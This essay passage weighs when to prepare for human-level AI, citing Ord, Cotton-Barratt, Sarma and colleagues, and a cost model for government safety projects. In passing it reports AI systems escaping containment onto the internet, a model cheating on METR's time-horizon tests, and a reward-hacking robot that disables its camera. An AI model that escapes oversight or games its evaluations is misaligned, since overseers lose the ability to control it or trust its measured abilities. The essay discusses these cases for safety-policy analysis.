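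Yudkowsky's prediction has held up fairly well. He imagined a late stage in which some cautious people would say that AGI was 15 years off, while others would object that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and experts still disagree by decades. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that people had also proposed success at chess, Go, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent, but AI succeeded at each without convincing most people. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis hasn't produced agreement either, though the proof is only two weeks old.

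However, Grace (2021) replied to Yudkowsky that people often deal with risks without an alarm. A reader of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, found little evidence that people coordinate well *before* a disaster, and gave COVID-19 and global warming as counterexamples. Foreign policy experts are also pessimistic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (2026), over 70% said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

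A more hopeful suggestion also comes from the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. People obey fire alarms partly because they practiced as children. Governments and companies could likewise choose a future AI achievement, even a slightly arbitrary one, and rehearse their response to it.

### When to spend the effort

The drawback of starting early is that people know less about the problem. Ord calls this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). A researcher who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that companies are building another kind, or that someone else would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research might easily be worth less than a tenth as much if people did it then rather than later.

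He also gives four reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- *Course setting.* If people are heading in the wrong direction, finding out early saves more wasted effort.
- *Self-improvement.* Someone who gets a useful degree at 22 can use it for longer than someone who gets it at 50.
- *Growth.* An hour spent recruiting other people could lead to a hundred hours of work later.
- *Serial depth.* Some research has to happen in stages, and adding people at the end can't make up for lost years.

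Ord therefore recommended starting with general preparation and leaving most of the technical work for later. But he assumed that most of the risk was at least 25 years away, since experts' median dates at the time were 2040 to 2050.

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that uncertainty about the date favors doing more technical work early. If human-level AI comes late, many other people will have decades to work on it, but if it comes soon, only people working today can help. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares an extra unit of safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with one aimed at AI arriving in the following 50 ("later"):

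value for soon / value for later = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the chance that AI arrives in that period, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work that people will do before AI arrives. The last ratio is upside down because of diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the total work, so each doubling of the work adds the same amount to that chance. An extra year of research then does ten times as much good when added to 1,000 years of research as when added to 10,000.

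He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought early arrival much less likely.

This calculation assumes that today's work doesn't attract more work in future. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work on each problem grows exponentially from the work already done. The calculation then uses past work instead of total work and gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work aimed at later arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at earlier arrival. He expected the truth to be somewhere in between.

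Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave such varied estimates that neither of his results is precise. In the first calculation, multiplying all their lowest figures gives about 0.12, and multiplying all their highest gives about 150. The probabilities have also clearly changed since 2015. LEAP's experts give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and another 40% chance of arriving later this century. Because those chances are about equal, the ratio between them is about 1 instead of 0.22. This raises his two results to 15 and 3, so both now favor work aimed at early arrival. His other inputs have probably changed too, since far more people now work on AI safety.

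The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that donors should probably spend more now. Projects that take more than a year or two to pay off can still be worth funding. Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), puts the median date for AI that transforms the world at 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect and sees a 1 in 5 chance that such AI will arrive before then, so writing one keeps about 80% of its expected value.

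Ord wants governments and universities to prepare more for an early arrival, but suspects that people who already specialize in AI risk may be betting on it too heavily. Plans for a late arrival also have to allow for how much the world may have changed. By 2035 there may be different leading companies and governments and much higher unemployment, so a plan that depends on who runs OpenAI today might be useless.

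Some work is useful whether human-level AI arrives early or late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that research aimed at early arrival also trains people who can work on other problems if AI comes late. It adds that some preparations for a late arrival lose value if they are delayed.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave the best-known argument for waiting in 2015. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had yet set foot on the planet, so there was nothing useful to do about crowding there.

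Russell replied that the world was already investing heavily in getting to "Mars", and that a better comparison would be planning to move there without considering what people would breathe. This is a good answer to the objection that the problem is too remote. But Ng's comparison also suggests that people can't solve a problem whose details they don't know, and the history of AI safety offers some support for this. In 2017 Yudkowsky described alignment researchers as trying to get a reinforcement learner to identify a goal within its model of the world. Within a few years the leading systems were language models, and much of the earlier work didn't directly apply to them.

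Other early work has aged better. In 2010 Chalmers considered keeping an AI in a sealed virtual world until people knew it was safe, but doubted that it would stay contained if it could communicate with anyone. Containment became a practical problem in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, warned that AI might get a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In one example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess turns off its camera. Ten years later, METR couldn't get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

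Both papers probably stayed relevant because the problems they described don't depend on how the AI works. But AI still cheats and escapes, so describing these problems early did not solve them.

One piece of early safety research changed how companies build AI. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two video clips looked more like a backflip. OpenAI later used the same basic method to make language models follow instructions, which led to ChatGPT. The method made AI easier to steer but also much easier to sell, so it may have shortened the time available for other safety work.

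Outside AI, clear successes are hard to find. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked at 20 attempts to deal with a new kind of problem at least a decade in advance, and rated only six as promising for further study. The other 14 may not have failed, because the ratings also depended on factors like how much feedback people got. The promising cases include the development of encryption that quantum computers can't break and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

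The encryption case is encouraging because the date was unknown there too. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. The American standards agency published its first replacements in 2024, when nobody had yet built such a computer. However, cryptographers knew from Shor's result exactly what they had to defend against, and nobody has such a precise description of what a superintelligent AI could do.

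Thinking about a problem for a long time can also produce practical ideas that a rushed effort might miss. In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they were destroying nuclear bombers by sawing the planes in half where the other side's surveillance could see them. But people came up with this idea decades after the bombers first existed, so it is better evidence for thinking for a long time than for starting early.

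These examples support only a modest version of the premise. Early thought has identified real problems and sometimes led to useful methods, but it has rarely produced finished solutions to problems that people couldn't yet observe.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

Talking about the singularity could also make things worse. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of early AGI attract money and talented people, which may bring AGI sooner, while forecasts of late arrival may encourage complacency. Moore's law similarly influenced what it predicted. It began as an observation about computer chips, but chipmakers then used it to plan their investments. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that fell behind the curve expected to lose.

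The early history of nuclear weapons is a more worrying example. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and kept his patent secret so that Germany wouldn't learn from it. In 1939, fearing a German atomic bomb, he helped persuade the American government to study building one. Germany never came close to building a bomb, but the United States built two kinds and used both. Szilard's fear was reasonable given what he knew. A government that expects a rival to reach superintelligence first could make a similar mistake.

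Forecasts can also serve as marketing for AI companies, but the companies would have that motive whether or not the forecasts were true.

Wrong forecasts can do damage too. Ord worries that people will dismiss the whole subject if a widely reported year, such as 2027, passes without incident. He thinks experts should give a range of dates instead. Cotton-Barratt notes that researchers who prepare for an outcome with a 1% chance will look foolish 99% of the time, even if the preparation was worthwhile. That may discourage people from such work, especially if it takes twenty years of their career.

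These are good arguments against careless publicity, but they don't apply to most of the thinking Chalmers had in mind. A researcher can study how to contain an AI without announcing a date or urging anyone to build one first.

### Sorting decisions by date

People often argue that governments should plan for early arrival because preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues agree that dangerous AI without safeguards could do severe harm, and that early investment in testing and expertise would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. But they warn that preparing too early can also mean bad regulation. Strict rules may protect large companies from start-ups, block defensive uses of AI, and discourage research that nobody will ever know could have been done. If nobody weighed these harms, the possibility of catastrophe could justify almost any precaution.

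They suggest looking for measures that work reasonably well whenever AGI arrives, and saying openly which others depend on the date. The table applies this approach to several decisions.

| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Hire government experts who can test AI models | At any date, since current models need testing too |
| Set up channels for international cooperation | At any date |
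| Tighten security around a model that could help design a pathogen | When tests show the ability, even if the model isn't on sale |
| Pay for retraining and extra unemployment benefits | When job losses appear, though the system for paying has to exist already |
| Impose strict emergency rules on AI companies | Only if very capable AI is probably near |
| Wait to see how AI affects jobs before preparing | Only if it is probably far off |
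| Start research that needs ten years to be useful | Only if there is a good chance of having ten years |

Sarma and colleagues also want steady support for American AI research, regardless of when human-level AI arrives. This makes sense for a country worried about competition, but someone who thinks a dangerous intelligence explosion is near is unlikely to want to fund research that would bring it sooner.

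Triggers avoid the need to agree on a date, but people can still dispute whether one has been met. One of Sarma and colleagues' triggers is that AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. That is some way off if one counts only the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude led in August, but it has already happened if one counts the more than 90% in which Claude at least collaborated. Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic responses for this reason, and note that AI has passed many remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy. A rehearsed response would still be better than none, as long as somebody has the authority to decide when to use it.

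### The cost of being early or late

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a government considers building a system to test advanced AI and respond to emergencies. The system would take five years to build and cost $2 billion a year. If it were ready when human-level AI arrived, it would prevent $100 billion of damage. The government can start now or wait five years. Starting now would cost about $10 billion more than waiting. All these figures are invented.

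| Human-level AI arrives | If the government starts now | If it waits five years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2032 | Not ready | Not ready | Wait, saving up to $10 billion |
| 2032 to 2036 | Ready | Not ready | Start now, for a net gain of $90 billion |
| 2037 or later | Ready | Ready | Wait, saving $10 billion |

Starting now is better only if human-level AI arrives between 2032 and 2036. An early start costs $10 billion, which is 10% of $100 billion, so the government should start now if the chance of arrival in those years is above 10%.

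Ana and Ben, the imaginary forecasters from the beginning, would give different advice. Ana thinks there is a 25% chance that human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, or about 12.5% for these five years, so she expects a net gain of $2.5 billion from starting now. Ben puts the chance for the same five years at about 9%, so he expects a net loss of $1 billion. If half of the early spending were useful anyway, for example because the new experts could also find security flaws in current AI, the real cost of starting early would be $5 billion, and both would advise starting now.

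Someone almost certain that human-level AI will arrive by 2029 should also oppose the project, even though they are more alarmed than Ana, because the project wouldn't be ready in time. They should want measures that take months, such as an agreement on when companies will stop training. Sarma and colleagues say that many of their own proposals would come too late if the shortest forecasts are right.

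The example also shows that waiting for a warning is safe only if the warning leaves enough time to respond. A sign that came two years before human-level AI would be too late for a project that takes five years, but early enough for an emergency rule that a government had already drafted.

### What institutions are doing now

Companies and governments have started to act without agreeing on when human-level AI will arrive. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), such training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough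 for its next use. OpenAI paused in response to an observed event, so the decision didn't require anyone to believe a particular timeline.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Testing is useful at any date, and the government would use the power to block only when a dangerous model appeared. One proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow, which makes most sense if an intelligence explosion could be near. Yet most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if it became law this month, they would begin in mid-2028, after the date at which the AI Futures forecasters expect a superhuman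 AI researcher.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, Axios reported. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The American treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations found that experts considered a deal between the two countries the most likely route to binding rules. An incident channel takes few resources and would be useful whether human-level AI arrives in 2028 or 2060, but limits on an intelligence explosion would need terms that each side could check.
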